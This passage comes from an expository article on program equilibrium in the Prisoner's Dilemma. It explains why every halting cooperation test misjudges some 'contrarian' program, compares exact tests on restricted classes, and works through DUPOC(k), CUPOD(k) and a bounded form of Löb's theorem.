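But the patched LenientBot is also a total program, so it has a contrarian of its own, and each further patch leaves another, as happens with testers for the halting problem. The designer could cover this whole sequence of contrarians at once. Each one follows mechanically from the one before and is longer, so a program can generate them in order until they are longer than the opponent's text, and check whether the opponent is among them. This program judges every contrarian in the sequence correctly, but because it is also total, it has a contrarian of its own that it misjudges.

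A list of forbidden texts would fail even if the rest of the program never changed, because every total program has infinitely many contrarians. A programmer can write another one by adding a comment to the template before filling in the blank. The new program runs P on its own text, including the comment, and returns the opposite, so P is wrong about it. Each possible comment gives a different contrarian, and there are infinitely many comments. If the programmer instead added the comment to the finished N, the new program would still reverse P's verdict on N's original text, and P might be right about the new program.

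The designer could use a rule instead of a list, such as defecting against every program that contains the designer's own program as a subroutine. The contrarian from the recipe contains that subroutine, so the new program defects and the contrarian cooperates, which replaces a false acceptance with a false rejection. Adding any rule that always halts still leaves a total program, so the theorem still applies.

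A patch can never produce a correct verdict on M. M reads and runs the patched program, so M's action depends on the new line. M cooperates if the line tells the program to defect against it, and defects if the line tells the program to cooperate. The program can avoid an error against M only by never answering.

### An error without a loss

P receives −1 if its match with a contrarian ends in (C,D), but 3 if it ends in (D,C). So the theorem shows that every total program must make an error, but not that it must lose points.

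Correcting the error can lower P's payoff. If P wrongly accepts N, a patch that defects against N raises P's payoff from −1 to 0, but if P wrongly rejects N, a patch that cooperates with N lowers it from 3 to 2. A designer who cares only about P's payoff against N would therefore correct only the false acceptance.

An unexploitable program never ends a match in (C,D), so its match with a contrarian always ends in (D,C). LimitBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only after a run in which the opponent returned C, and the opponent will return C again in the match. CliqueBot is also unexploitable. It defects against its contrarian because their texts differ, and the contrarian cooperates with everyone. In both cases, the theorem shows only that the program's test is not complete.

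Duclaux and colleagues use a similar argument to show that a search for short proofs must miss some true statement. Their AntiBot looks for a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects against its own copy. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Such a proof would make AntiBot cooperate, so the proven statement would be false. A sound proof system therefore contains no such proof, so the search fails and AntiBot defects. The statement that AntiBot defects against its copy is true, but it has no proof of k symbols or fewer.

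A program can also lose points without making an error. For any program X, Barasz and colleagues describe an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Even if X correctly predicts that this opponent will defect, and defects in return, it receives 0 where DefectBot would have received 3. They conclude that no program does best against every opponent, because for any feature of a program's code, some opponent can punish the program for having it.

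### Would anyone submit a contrarian?

One could object that a designer need not worry about contrarians, because they are built only to prove a theorem. Barasz and colleagues similarly write that one should not expect to meet TrollBot, one of their own examples, "arising naturally". TrollBot cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program cooperates with DefectBot.

The theorem is about which programs exist, so the objection does not affect it. If even one contrarian exists, a test cannot be right about every program, however unlikely anyone is to submit that contrarian. The test can still be right about the opponents it will probably meet.

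Whether a selfish player would submit a contrarian depends on which error it causes. Suppose the player knows P's source code and can work out how P will respond to N. If P cooperates, N earns 3, the highest possible payoff. If P defects, N earns −1, and the player would do better with DefectBot, which never earns less than 0. A player who wants to harm P's designer would not submit N in this case either, because N gives that designer 3. P's designer therefore has reason to expect a contrarian only if P wrongly accepts it.

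Simpler opponents can usually exploit a program like LenientBot. For example, a player can submit a program that counts to 1,000 and then returns D. This program needs neither a copy of LenientBot nor the recursion theorem.

Mismatches are common in the library of eight programs that Duclaux and colleagues studied, even though nobody built these programs as contrarians of one another. Of the 28 pairs of different programs, 13 end in (C,D) or (D,C), although two of these results rest on an unproved assumption about the length of proofs. The program closest to a contrarian is DBot, which runs its opponent against DefectBot and returns the opposite action. DBot thus defects against programs that DefectBot can exploit and cooperates with the rest. It ends in a mismatch with six of the other seven programs, but it earns a total of 0 against all eight programs, including its own copy, while DefectBot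 earns 6. Neither player uses DBot in any of the equilibria that Duclaux and colleagues found for this library.

They also added two "troll" programs to the library, one that defects only against DUPOC(k) and one that defects only against CUPOD(k). They then simulated populations in which programs that earn more than the average become more common. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation without the trolls, and 97.5% did with them. The trolls had an effect because the one aimed at DUPOC(k) cooperates with DefectBot, which earns 3 from it, while DUPOC(k) earns 0. This is only weak evidence that hostile programs are harmless, since the researchers chose all ten programs in the library. The trolls are also not contrarians, because they recognise an opponent's text instead of predicting its action.

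## When can a test be exact?

Every total program misjudges its contrarians, but a test can still be exact on a limited class of opponents, meaning that it gives the correct verdict on every program in the class. Let p be the program that runs the test. Two conditions must hold:

1. Some procedure that always halts works out what each member of the class does when it reads p's source code.
2. The class contains no contrarian of p.

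The test can still make errors on a class that meets condition 1. For example, running LimitBot's contrarian for long enough shows what it does, but LimitBot classifies it incorrectly.

If the rules of the game admit only members of the class, the test needs nothing more. Otherwise p must recognise members from their text and give all other programs the same verdict. Those other programs include the contrarians of p, so the error that the theorem requires occurs among them. The designs below all reject programs outside the class, but they differ in which cooperators they wrongly reject.

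### A fixed list of programs

The simplest exact test is a lookup table. The designer works out in advance whether each program on a list will cooperate and writes the answers into the test. But these programs read the table, which can change how they act, so the entries must still be correct once they are in place.

Let TableBot be a program with entries for six of the eight programs in the library of Duclaux and colleagues, which defects against everything else. The following entries are all correct:

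| Opponent | TableBot's action | What the opponent does |
|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C | cooperates with everyone |
| **DefectBot** | D | defects against everyone |
| **TitForTatBot** | C | runs TableBot against CooperateBot, gets C and returns C |
| **DBot** | C | runs TableBot against DefectBot, gets D and returns the opposite, C |
| **DUPOC(k)** | C | proves that TableBot cooperates with it, if k is large enough, and returns C |
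| **CUPOD(k)** | C | finds no proof that TableBot defects against it, and returns C |

Changing one entry can make another one wrong. If TableBot defected against CooperateBot, TitForTatBot would defect too, so TitForTatBot's entry would have to change to D. For DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k), the entry D would also be correct if k is large enough, because both programs would then defect. The designer can choose either entry for these two programs, and C gives TableBot a payoff of 2 instead of 0.

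An exact test does not necessarily earn more. TableBot earns 10 points against these six programs. DUPOC(k) earns 12, because it wrongly rejects DBot and CUPOD(k) and gets 3 points from each. Its result against DBot rests on the unproved assumption about proof lengths.

Some lists have no correct table even though no single program on them is a contrarian. Suppose program A does to p whatever p does to program B, and B does to p the opposite of what p does to A. To be right about both, p must treat A and B alike, because A copies its treatment of B, and also differently, because B reverses its treatment of A. Condition 2 must therefore exclude groups of programs that together act as a contrarian.

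Filling in a table can also take a lot of work. Duclaux and colleagues could not settle all the matches in their library by running the programs, because searching every proof up to the limit is finite but impractically long. Instead, they proved the outcomes in Lean, a language that checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines over about two months.

TableBot wrongly rejects every cooperator that is not on its list, including a copy of CooperateBot with one added comment. Barasz and colleagues object that, with such lists, all the reasoning about whom to trust happens outside the program.

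### Conditions that a model checker can decide

Restricting the programming language can make every opponent easy to analyse, with no need to name particular ones. Van der Hoek and colleagues designed a restricted language around model checking, a technique engineers use to verify systems with finitely many states. A model checker takes a description of a system and a formula about its present, past or future, and determines whether the system satisfies the formula.

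In this language, a program is a finite decision tree. Each branch has a condition, called a guard, and the two branches at each split have opposite guards, like "if" and "else". A basic guard is the condition that a certain player takes a certain action. Programmers can combine guards using "not", "or", and words for time such as "next", "eventually" and "at some earlier point". A guard may refer to the opponent's moves or the player's own, including moves still to come.

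A program for the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma makes a single choice, so its guard states when it cooperates. Van der Hoek and colleagues do not run the programs to find the result. They look for fixed points, which they call coherent outcomes and in which every action satisfies the guard on its branch. The table shows how many there can be:

| Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | Coherent outcomes |
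|---|---|---|
| always | if and only if player 1 does | (C,C) |
| if and only if player 2 does | if and only if player 1 does | (C,C) and (D,D) |
| if and only if player 2 does | if and only if player 1 defects | none |
| if and only if player 1 defects | under any condition | none |
| if and only if player 1 does | if and only if player 2 does | all four |

The guard "the opponent cooperates" is a perfect cooperation test in this framework. A player who uses it never reaches (C,D) or (D,C) in a coherent outcome, because either result would violate the guard. The test also does not depend on the wording of the opponent's program. If player 2 replaces "player 1 cooperates" with "it is not the case that player 1 does not cooperate", mutual cooperation remains coherent.

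The guard cannot be wrong because the framework assigns no outcome to any match in which it would be wrong. In the third row, Player 2 is a contrarian, and the set of outcomes is empty instead of containing a mismatch. In a real match, both programs would have to return something.

The main result of van der Hoek and colleagues is that deciding whether a coherent outcome exists is NP-complete. This places it among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, meaning in time that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof turns a logical formula into a game. One player for each variable chooses whether that variable is true, and an extra player has a rule that contradicts itself whenever the formula is false. The game has a coherent outcome exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true. Two players with one move each have only four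 outcomes to check, so the difficulty comes from adding players and rounds.

Van der Hoek and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees exactly one coherent outcome, which is that no decision depends on itself, directly or through other decisions. One can then settle the decisions in order, starting with those that depend on no others. Guards that refer only to earlier moves always meet this condition. For example, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who start by cooperating and then copy each other's previous move have a single coherent outcome, cooperation in every round.

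In a one-shot game, a guard cannot refer to earlier moves because there are none. If each player's guard refers to the other's current move, the dependencies form a loop. The condition that forbids loops therefore excludes the contrarian, which does the opposite of what it expects its opponent to do, but it also excludes two players who would each cooperate if the other did. A tester that accepts only opponents whose guards ignore its own move defects against both kinds of program. The contrarian then cooperates, so the tester has made a false rejection, while the reciprocating player defects and both lose the chance of mutual cooperation.

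### Agents that act on what is provable

Barasz and colleagues study a class in which two reciprocating players do have a single outcome. FairBot, their basic example, cooperates if and only if Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, proves that the opponent cooperates with it. It is DUPOC(k) without the limit k. FairBot belongs to the modal agents, whose actions depend only on which statements are provable about what the opponent does to them and to certain simpler modal agents. Writing □ for "it is provable that", FairBot's rule against an opponent Z is

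FairBot cooperates with Z ↔ □(Z cooperates with FairBot).

In the rule of any modal agent, every statement about the opponent must stand inside a □.

A program that followed FairBot's rule by searching for a proof would run forever against DefectBot, because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Barasz and colleagues avoid this by treating agents as formulas of arithmetic rather than as programs that run. An agent cooperates if its formula is true of the whole numbers and defects if it is false. FairBot therefore defects against DefectBot, because its formula is false when no proof exists.

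The actions can be calculated because reasoning about proofs follows simple laws. *A primer on provability logic* explains the logic, called GL, which adds the symbol □, meaning "it is provable that", to "and", "or" and "not". GL proves a formula exactly when Peano arithmetic proves every arithmetical statement of that form. If each unknown action appears only inside a □, the equations for a match have exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, and a computer program can find it. For example, only one outcome is possible when both players adopt the rule "I cooperate if it is provable that you do", whereas "I cooperate if you do" would allow two.

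The calculation fills in a table row by row, starting at row 0. In each row, □X counts as true if X is true in every earlier row. Row 0 has no earlier rows, so every □ statement is true there. The agents' rules then give their actions in that row. The early rows describe situations in which arithmetic can prove falsehoods. The actions eventually stop changing from row to row, and these final values are the agents' real actions.

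The table below does this for FairBot against three opponents, listing FairBot's action first. ReverseBot is a modal agent that cooperates unless it is provable that its opponent cooperates with it.

| Row | Against FairBot | Against DefectBot | Against ReverseBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | (C,C) | (C,D) | (C,D) |
| **1** | (C,C) | (D,D) | (D,D) |
| **2** | (C,C) | (D,D) | (D,C) |
| **3 and later** | (C,C) | (D,D) | (D,C) |

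The rows of the table always stop changing eventually. Each □ statement starts out true and can become false only once, because if the statement inside the □ is false in one row, the □ statement is false in all later rows. Once a row leaves every □ statement unchanged, all later rows repeat it. The number of □ statements in the agents' rules therefore limits how many rows there are to fill in, so the calculation ends even though the agents' own searches have no limit.

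Two of the researchers behind the Barasz paper wrote a program that computes these outcomes and used it to check the paper's examples. *A primer on provability logic* notes that deciding what GL proves is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast for all long formulas. The program handled the paper's short formulas easily.

An observer can thus determine exactly what any modal agent does to any other. The agents' own tests are less accurate. In the table above, for example, FairBot wrongly rejects ReverseBot. Modal agents can also miss chances for mutual cooperation. Barasz and colleagues describe WaitFairBot, a family of agents that resemble FairBot but whose cooperation can be proved only after adding a chain of axioms, each stating that the system before it is consistent. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot also defects against the members of this family that need a long enough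 chain, and they defect in return.

### A program that judges modal agents

A player who must submit a program p that halts can use the same calculation to judge modal opponents. Since p halts, the steps of its run give a proof in Peano arithmetic of whichever action it takes. For each of its two possible actions, p can therefore replace "p cooperates" in the opponent's rule with "true" or "false" and calculate the value of the resulting formula, which has no unknowns. If the opponent's rule mentions simpler agents, p first works out its own action against those.

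| Opponent's action if p cooperates | Opponent's action if p defects | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| C | C | accept |
| D | D | reject |
| C | D | either, and accepting pays 2 instead of 0 |
| D | C | none |

The last row describes a contrarian. ReverseBot belongs there because, whenever p cooperates, ReverseBot can prove it. Every halting program therefore has contrarians among the modal agents, and p can be exact only on the rest. The calculation also identifies the contrarians, so p can determine which modal agents it will misjudge.

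This method requires p to read the opponent's modal rule from its text, for example because the players have agreed on a notation. The method rejects cooperators that do not use the notation, such as a CooperateBot written in Python.

A program that no agent in the class can exploit may still be exploited by one outside it. JustBot, another example from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates with an opponent if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because JustBot behaves exactly like FairBot and modal agents treat two opponents alike if those opponents provably behave alike. A modal agent that cooperates with FairBot therefore cooperates with JustBot too. But an ordinary program can compare source code and cooperate only with an exact copy of FairBot. JustBot cooperates with this program, which defects, so JustBot gets −1.

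### Certificates

The opponent's designer can also supply the evidence. In this arrangement, a program that wants to cooperate carries a certificate, which is a written proof that it cooperates with the tester. The tester does not look for a proof itself and only checks the one it receives:

```
CertBot(opponent):
    proof = the certificate in the opponent's text
    if proof shows that the opponent returns C against CertBot:
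        return C
    return D
```

Critch and colleagues give their agents a function that takes the opponent's source code, a statement about the opponent and a proposed proof, and returns whether the proof is valid. Their proof-searching agents call it on every string up to a length limit, while CertBot calls it once. With an alphabet of 20 symbols and a limit of 100, the search would have to check about 10¹³⁰ strings.

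CertBot always halts, because the opponent's text is finite and each line of a proof must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Like DUPOC(k), it is unexploitable if the proof system is sound.

If the certificate is in a comment, the proof is only about the program without the comment, so it does not have to describe itself. Every program that ignores its opponent and returns C has a certificate, because the record of its run is a proof that it returns C.

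This applies to the program Q that runs M and then cooperates. If M halts, the record of its run certifies Q, and if M runs forever, Q does not cooperate and no certificate exists. CertBot never has to decide whether M halts, because Q's designer has to show that it does. If M searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the designer needs to find a counterexample, or at least prove that one exists.

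CertBot is a total program, so it has a contrarian N. N carries no valid certificate, so CertBot defects and N cooperates, which is a false rejection. If someone then adds a comment to the finished N that contains the record of N's run, the new program still runs CertBot on the old text, finds that CertBot defects, and cooperates. The certificate is valid, so CertBot cooperates too. The two versions act identically against every opponent, but CertBot is wrong only about the one without a certificate. If the programmer instead puts the certificate into the template from which N reconstructs its own text, N runs CertBot on the text with the certificate. That certificate cannot be valid, because CertBot would then cooperate and N would defect, although the certificate proved that N cooperates.

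Certificates are harder to write for programs that react to their opponents. The designer of such a program must usually know CertBot's text before the game, since the proof has to establish what the program does against CertBot. When CertBot wrongly rejects a cooperator, it can also cause another program to defect. For example, TitForTatBot contains a plain CooperateBot without a certificate and runs its opponent against it. CertBot defects in that run, so TitForTatBot defects against CertBot and cannot truthfully certify that it cooperates.

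CertBot has a further problem when it faces a copy of itself. Each copy's certificate must prove that the other copy will cooperate, and therefore that the other copy will find that same certificate valid. The designer cannot do this by writing out the steps of the check, because a certificate that contained a record of its own check would have to be longer than itself. One solution is to make CertBot also accept any program whose text matches its own after comments are removed from both. The test remains sound because such an opponent follows the same rule and so accepts CertBot.

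### Who is wrongly rejected

| Test | Exact on | Cooperators it wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Lookup table** | the programs on the list, if the entries are consistent | every cooperator not on the list |
| **Model checking** | programs in the guard language whose conditions do not depend on the tester's move | cooperators in other languages, and contrarians |
| **Calculation for modal agents** | modal agents in the agreed notation, except contrarians | cooperators in other notations, and contrarians |
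| **Certificates** | all programs that do not cooperate, and cooperators with a valid certificate | cooperators without a valid certificate |

The designs also differ in who can fix the rejection of a cooperator, and how. With a lookup table, only the tester's designer can fix it, by adding the program to the list. With a restricted language, the cooperator's designer can rewrite the program in that language, if the language can express what the program does. With a certificate, the cooperator's designer can keep the program as it is and attach a proof, but someone has to find that proof first. DUPOC(k) searches for the proof itself, so a cooperator needs no certificate as long as a proof of at most k symbols exists.

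## How do proof-searching programs choose which error to accept?

A program that searches for a proof about its opponent must still return an action if it finds none. Its designer chooses this default action in advance, and the choice determines which error the program can make. When the search fails, DUPOC(k) defects, while CUPOD(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", cooperates.

### A search with a limit

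Critch and colleagues define both programs in Python. In outline, they work as follows:

```
DUPOC(k)(opponent):
    for each text of at most k symbols:
        if the text proves that the opponent returns C against DUPOC(k):
            return C
    return D

CUPOD(k)(opponent):
    for each text of at most k symbols:
        if the text proves that the opponent returns D against CUPOD(k):
            return D
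    return C
```

The opponent can be written in any programming language, because the proofs are in Peano arithmetic or an extension of it, which can describe what any program computes.

The limit k makes DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k) real programs. Their search always ends because only finitely many texts have at most k symbols. Without the limit, the search could run forever, as FairBot's would against DefectBot. No program that always halts could replace the unlimited search, because none can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. Oesterheld therefore notes that DUPOC without a limit is not a program in the usual sense.

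Trying every text in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with k. But the results below do not depend on the order, so a designer can put promising proofs first. Critch and colleagues point out that if the first text is a proof that DUPOC(k) cooperates with a copy of itself, two copies will finish in a fraction of a second.

### The default action decides the error

If its proof system is sound, DUPOC(k) makes no false acceptances, because it cooperates only when it has proved that its opponent cooperates. The outcome is therefore never (C,D), for any opponent or any k.

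DUPOC(k) is never exploited, and the same argument with C and D exchanged shows that CUPOD(k) never exploits its opponent. CUPOD(k) defects only after finding a proof that its opponent defects, so the outcome is never (D,C).

| | DUPOC(k) | CUPOD(k) |
|---|---|---|
| **Action if it finds a proof** | C | D |
| **Action if it finds none** | D | C |
| **Outcome that cannot occur** | (C,D) | (D,C) |
| **Error that can occur** | false rejection | false acceptance |
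| **Property of its test** | sound | complete |

A verdict based on a proof is always correct, so DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k) make errors only when they use their default action. A program that searched for proofs of cooperation and also for proofs of defection would have the same problem, because it would still need a default for when it found neither. It would follow the same rule as DUPOC(k) if that default were D, and the same rule as CUPOD(k) if it were C.

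### An example of each error

Critch and colleagues illustrate CUPOD's error with CUPOD(10) against DefectBot. DefectBot defects, but no proof of this fits into 10 characters, so CUPOD(10) cooperates. This is a false acceptance, and CUPOD(10) scores one point less than it would by defecting. With a limit of a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, CUPOD finds a proof and defects. If its limit is too small, DUPOC makes the opposite error and defects against CooperateBot.

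A higher limit corrects both of these errors, but some error remains at every limit. DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k) are total programs, so each has a contrarian, and a match between a program and its contrarian ends in (C,D) or (D,C). Each program's guarantee rules out one of these outcomes:

- **DUPOC(k) against its contrarian.** The outcome cannot be (C,D), so it is (D,C). The contrarian always plays the same action, so it cooperates with everyone, but DUPOC(k) rejects it.
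- **CUPOD(k) against its contrarian.** The outcome cannot be (D,C), so it is (C,D). The contrarian defects against everyone, and CUPOD(k) accepts it.

DUPOC(k)'s contrarian cooperates, and this can be proved, since the contrarian halts and a full record of its run shows that it returns C. But that record includes DUPOC(k)'s entire failed search. Any proof that the contrarian cooperates must have more than k symbols, because DUPOC(k) would have found one of k symbols or fewer and cooperated.

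### Löb's theorem

It is harder to work out what happens when DUPOC(k) plays its own copy. It cooperates only if it first finds a proof that it cooperates. The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. As before, □p means that p is provable. Löb's theorem is that, for any statement p,

if Peano arithmetic proves □p → p, then it proves p.

The condition □p → p means "if p is provable, then p is true". Everything arithmetic proves is true, but by Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove □p → p only when it can also prove p. Critch illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open conjecture in number theory. If arithmetic could prove the seemingly harmless claim that the Riemann hypothesis is true if it is provable, then it would also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false.

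Gödel's incompleteness theorems are special cases of Löb's theorem, according to Critch and colleagues. If p is the false statement 0 = 1, then □p → p is equivalent to the statement that arithmetic never proves 0 = 1, meaning that arithmetic is consistent. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it also proves 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent.

For some statements the condition is easy to prove, because a proof of the statement would make it true. The logician Raymond Smullyan told a story about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it, and used Löb's theorem to argue that the cure must work. A DUPOC program facing its copy is similar, because a proof that it cooperates makes it cooperate.

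### The bounded form

Löb's theorem does not limit the length of the proof, and DUPOC(k) needs one of at most k symbols. Critch therefore proved a bounded version, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published in 2019. Write □ₙp for "p has a proof of at most n symbols", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. In the case needed here, the theorem is as follows:

If the proof system proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

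For large enough k, the proof of p(k) also fits into k symbols. The theorem holds for proof systems that can describe every computable function, introduce abbreviations in proofs, and write the number k in about log k symbols, as decimal notation does. If a statement has a proof of n symbols, the system must also be able to prove that fact, and the length of this second proof must not grow too fast with n.

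Let p(k) be the statement that DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, DUPOC(k) finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. This implication follows from DUPOC's code, so the proof system can prove it for every k. By the theorem, DUPOC(k) and its copy therefore cooperate for all large k.

The proof of the theorem shows where the short proof comes from. Let g = (log k)², which is much smaller than k when k is large.

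1. Construct a statement Ψ that means "if Ψ has a proof of at most g symbols, then DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy". A statement can refer to itself by the same method that lets a program contain its own text.
2. Suppose that Ψ has a proof of at most g symbols. Then there is also a fairly short proof that this proof exists. Put the two proofs together. The first shows that if Ψ has a short proof, DUPOC(k) cooperates, and the second shows that Ψ has a short proof. The combined text proves that DUPOC(k) cooperates.
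3. For large k, the combined text has fewer than k symbols, so DUPOC(k) finds it, or another proof of the same statement, and cooperates.
4. Steps 2 and 3 show that if Ψ has a proof of at most g symbols, DUPOC(k) cooperates. This is exactly what Ψ means, so these steps are a proof of Ψ.
5. The proof in step 4 covers all large values of k at once, so its length is fixed. Applying it to one particular k adds only a multiple of log k symbols. For large k, the result has fewer than g symbols. Ψ therefore does have a short proof, and by step 4 DUPOC(k) cooperates.

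The proof shows that a threshold exists but does not calculate it.

Step 2 uses a proof that a given proof exists. Critch and colleagues assume that this proof is at most a constant number of times longer than the given one. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, for a particular proof system they specified. The weaker bound is still enough because the argument applies it only to very short proofs, and a fixed power of log k is smaller than k once k is large enough. The Lean proof of the bound took about 96,000 lines, more than half of their formalisation.

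### Two DUPOCs cooperate and two CUPODs defect

The same argument with C and D exchanged applies to CUPOD. If there is a proof of at most k symbols that CUPOD(k) defects against its copy, CUPOD(k) finds it and defects. By the bounded theorem, two copies of CUPOD(k) therefore defect against each other when k is large.

| | k too small for any proof | k large |
|---|---|---|
| **DUPOC(k) against its copy** | (D,D) | (C,C) |
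| **CUPOD(k) against its copy** | (C,C) | (D,D) |

Neither program makes an error in any case in the table. But two players who submit CUPOD(k) with a large k get 0 each, while two who submit DUPOC(k) get 2 each.

Critch and colleagues put the DUPOC question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty at several talks. After around five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% wrongly predicted that the search would find nothing and that DUPOC(k) would defect. Critch had earlier asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either gave the wrong answer or supported the right one with an invalid argument, such as that the programs will cooperate because cooperating is better for them. He says he also got it wrong at first. These polls were informal, but they suggest that intuition is a poor guide to such matches.

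DUPOC(k) can prove that its copy cooperates because the statement Ψ refers to itself. People often expect an infinite regress, in which DUPOC(k) needs a proof that the copy finds a proof that DUPOC(k) finds a proof, and so on. No finite proof could write out every level, but the self-reference makes that unnecessary.

With a large enough k, DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k) each do the opposite of their default when they meet a copy of themselves, because only the non-default action is self-fulfilling. A proof that DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy would cause it to cooperate, but a proof that it defects would have no effect, because DUPOC(k) does not search for such proofs. Similarly, only defection is self-fulfilling for CUPOD(k), which searches for proofs of defection.

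CUPOD seems kinder than DUPOC because it gives opponents the benefit of the doubt and never exploits them. Critch and colleagues report that many readers therefore expect it to reach mutual cooperation more easily. They suggest a parallel with two organisations that cooperate mainly because they do not understand each other, where each would defect if it could confidently predict that the other will. If the organisations become transparent to each other, a prediction of defection can be self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues advise institutions to move towards policies like DUPOC's before revealing their inner workings. The theorems concern programs that search for formal proofs, so they do not establish this advice for institutions.

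### Whether either pair is an equilibrium

Two copies of DUPOC(k) with a large k form a program equilibrium. DUPOC(k) never cooperates with a defector, so no opponent can get 3 points against it or earn more than the 2 points from mutual cooperation. *Math for AI safety* (2026) stresses that the two programs cooperate without checking that they are copies of each other.

Two copies of CUPOD(k) with a large k are not a program equilibrium, because each player gets 0 and either one could get 3 by submitting CUPOD(k)'s contrarian instead.

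A DUPOC program cannot do better against its copy by defecting. Critch imagines two such programs running on separate computers in separate rooms and printing their actions at the same moment. Neither printout can affect the other, so it might seem that one program could gain a point by printing D. But the other program cooperates only because it has proved that the first will print C. If the first printed D, no such proof would exist, and the other would defect as well. In general, no opponent can defect while DUPOC(k) cooperates.

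The result also holds for a version that chooses at random. Critch and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and then itself cooperates with probability q. For q of at least 0.5 and large k, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 80% when q is 0.9.

### DUPOC against CUPOD

When DUPOC(k) meets CUPOD(k), there is no obvious self-fulfilling statement to which the bounded theorem could apply. In 2022, Critch and colleagues listed the outcome as an open problem and conjectured that it is (D,C) for large k. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved, for their proof system, that it is (D,C) for every k.

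Their proof uses the fact that exchanging C and D everywhere in DUPOC(k) gives CUPOD(k). The two programs search for proofs of these statements:

- **DUPOC(k)** searches for a proof that CUPOD(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k).
- **CUPOD(k)** searches for a proof that DUPOC(k) defects against CUPOD(k).

Exchanging C and D in the first statement changes "cooperates" to "defects" and swaps the two programs, which gives the second statement. The proof then has three steps:

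1. Exchanging C and D throughout a proof of either statement gives a proof of the other, with the same number of symbols. The two searches therefore both succeed or both fail.
2. Suppose both succeed. Then CUPOD(k) defects, although DUPOC(k) has found a proof that it cooperates. A sound proof system contains no such proof, so this is impossible.
3. Both searches therefore fail, and both programs take their default action. DUPOC(k) defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates.

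When DUPOC(k) plays CUPOD(k), the outcome is (D,C). DUPOC(k) rejects a cooperator and CUPOD(k) accepts a defector, so both errors occur in one match. DUPOC(k) receives 3 and CUPOD(k) receives −1. DUPOC(k) searches for a proof that CUPOD(k) cooperates, and CUPOD(k) searches for a proof that DUPOC(k) defects. Both statements are true, but neither has a proof of at most k symbols, for any value of k.

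Critch and colleagues had considered a symmetry argument and found a gap in it. Swapping C and D in the two programs does not swap them inside the proof checker that both programs use. If the checker treats C and D differently, a proof about one action might not turn into an equally long proof about the other, in which case step 1 would fail.

Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap with a proof system that adds to Peano arithmetic a symbol for each action and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. They include the axiom in both orders, so swapping the symbols turns each version into the other.

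Proofs must also refer to programs. Arithmetic does this with code numbers, but an ordinary numeral contains no C or D to exchange. Duclaux and colleagues instead name each program by an expression that contains the two action symbols, so exchanging them turns the name of DUPOC(k) into the name of CUPOD(k).

The theorem does not cover other proof systems. For example, in a system that fixes C as 0 and D as 1, exchanging the actions could change the length of a proof, so one search might succeed where the other fails. Critch and colleagues made their conjecture about proof systems in general, and the theorem does not settle it in that general form.

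Duclaux and colleagues used Lean, with only its three standard axioms, to check the theorem and the result that two DUPOCs cooperate. Lean cannot check whether the definitions describe the game correctly, so a reader who wants to rely on the results must still check ten basic ones, such as those of proof length and of what a program plays.

### Legible cooperation

DUPOC(k) cooperates only if the opponent's cooperation is legible, meaning that another program can verify it within its budget. CooperateBot is legible to DUPOC(k) for any reasonably large k. DUPOC's contrarian cooperates just as reliably, but not legibly. Critch and colleagues give the example of opponents made of "spaghetti code" (tangled code that is hard to follow), whose cooperation DUPOC(k) does not reward because it cannot analyse them efficiently.

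A designer who expects to meet DUPOC(k) has a reason to write a program that cooperates and is easy to analyse.

DUPOC(k) can also cooperate with programs that cooperate only under certain conditions. One such program runs its opponent and returns the same action. It always halts against DUPOC(k), because DUPOC(k) always halts. If there is a proof of at most k symbols that this program cooperates, DUPOC(k) cooperates, and then the program does too. Its cooperation is therefore self-fulfilling, so by the bounded theorem both cooperate when k is large, even though one searches for proofs and the other simulates.

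Critch calls a program G-fair if the proof system can prove that the program cooperates whenever there is a proof, at most k + G(ℓ) symbols long, that its opponent cooperates with it. Here k is the program's own limit, ℓ is the length of the opponent's source code and G is an increasing function. He proved that if G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs cooperate with each other once both of their limits are large enough.

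The two programs may have different limits, different code, and different ways of searching for proofs. One could be in C++ and the other in Python, a difference that makes two CliqueBots defect. The proof again relies on a self-fulfilling statement that the two programs cooperate whenever both of their limits are above some number. A short proof of this statement yields a proof about any particular pair of limits, with only a few more symbols to write the limits down. Each program then finds a proof that the other cooperates, so it cooperates too.

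The extra allowance G(ℓ) matters when the limits are very different. A proof about an opponent has to write down the opponent's limit, and a program with a small limit might not have room for it. Plain DUPOC(k) has no such allowance, so it is G-fair only for G = 0, whereas Critch's theorem requires a G that grows faster than ℓ. Critch and colleagues still describe DUPOC(k) as cooperating, "roughly speaking", with every opponent that always cooperates with legible cooperators. For a DUPOC program with a fixed limit, this loosely summarizes the theorem but does not strictly follow from it.

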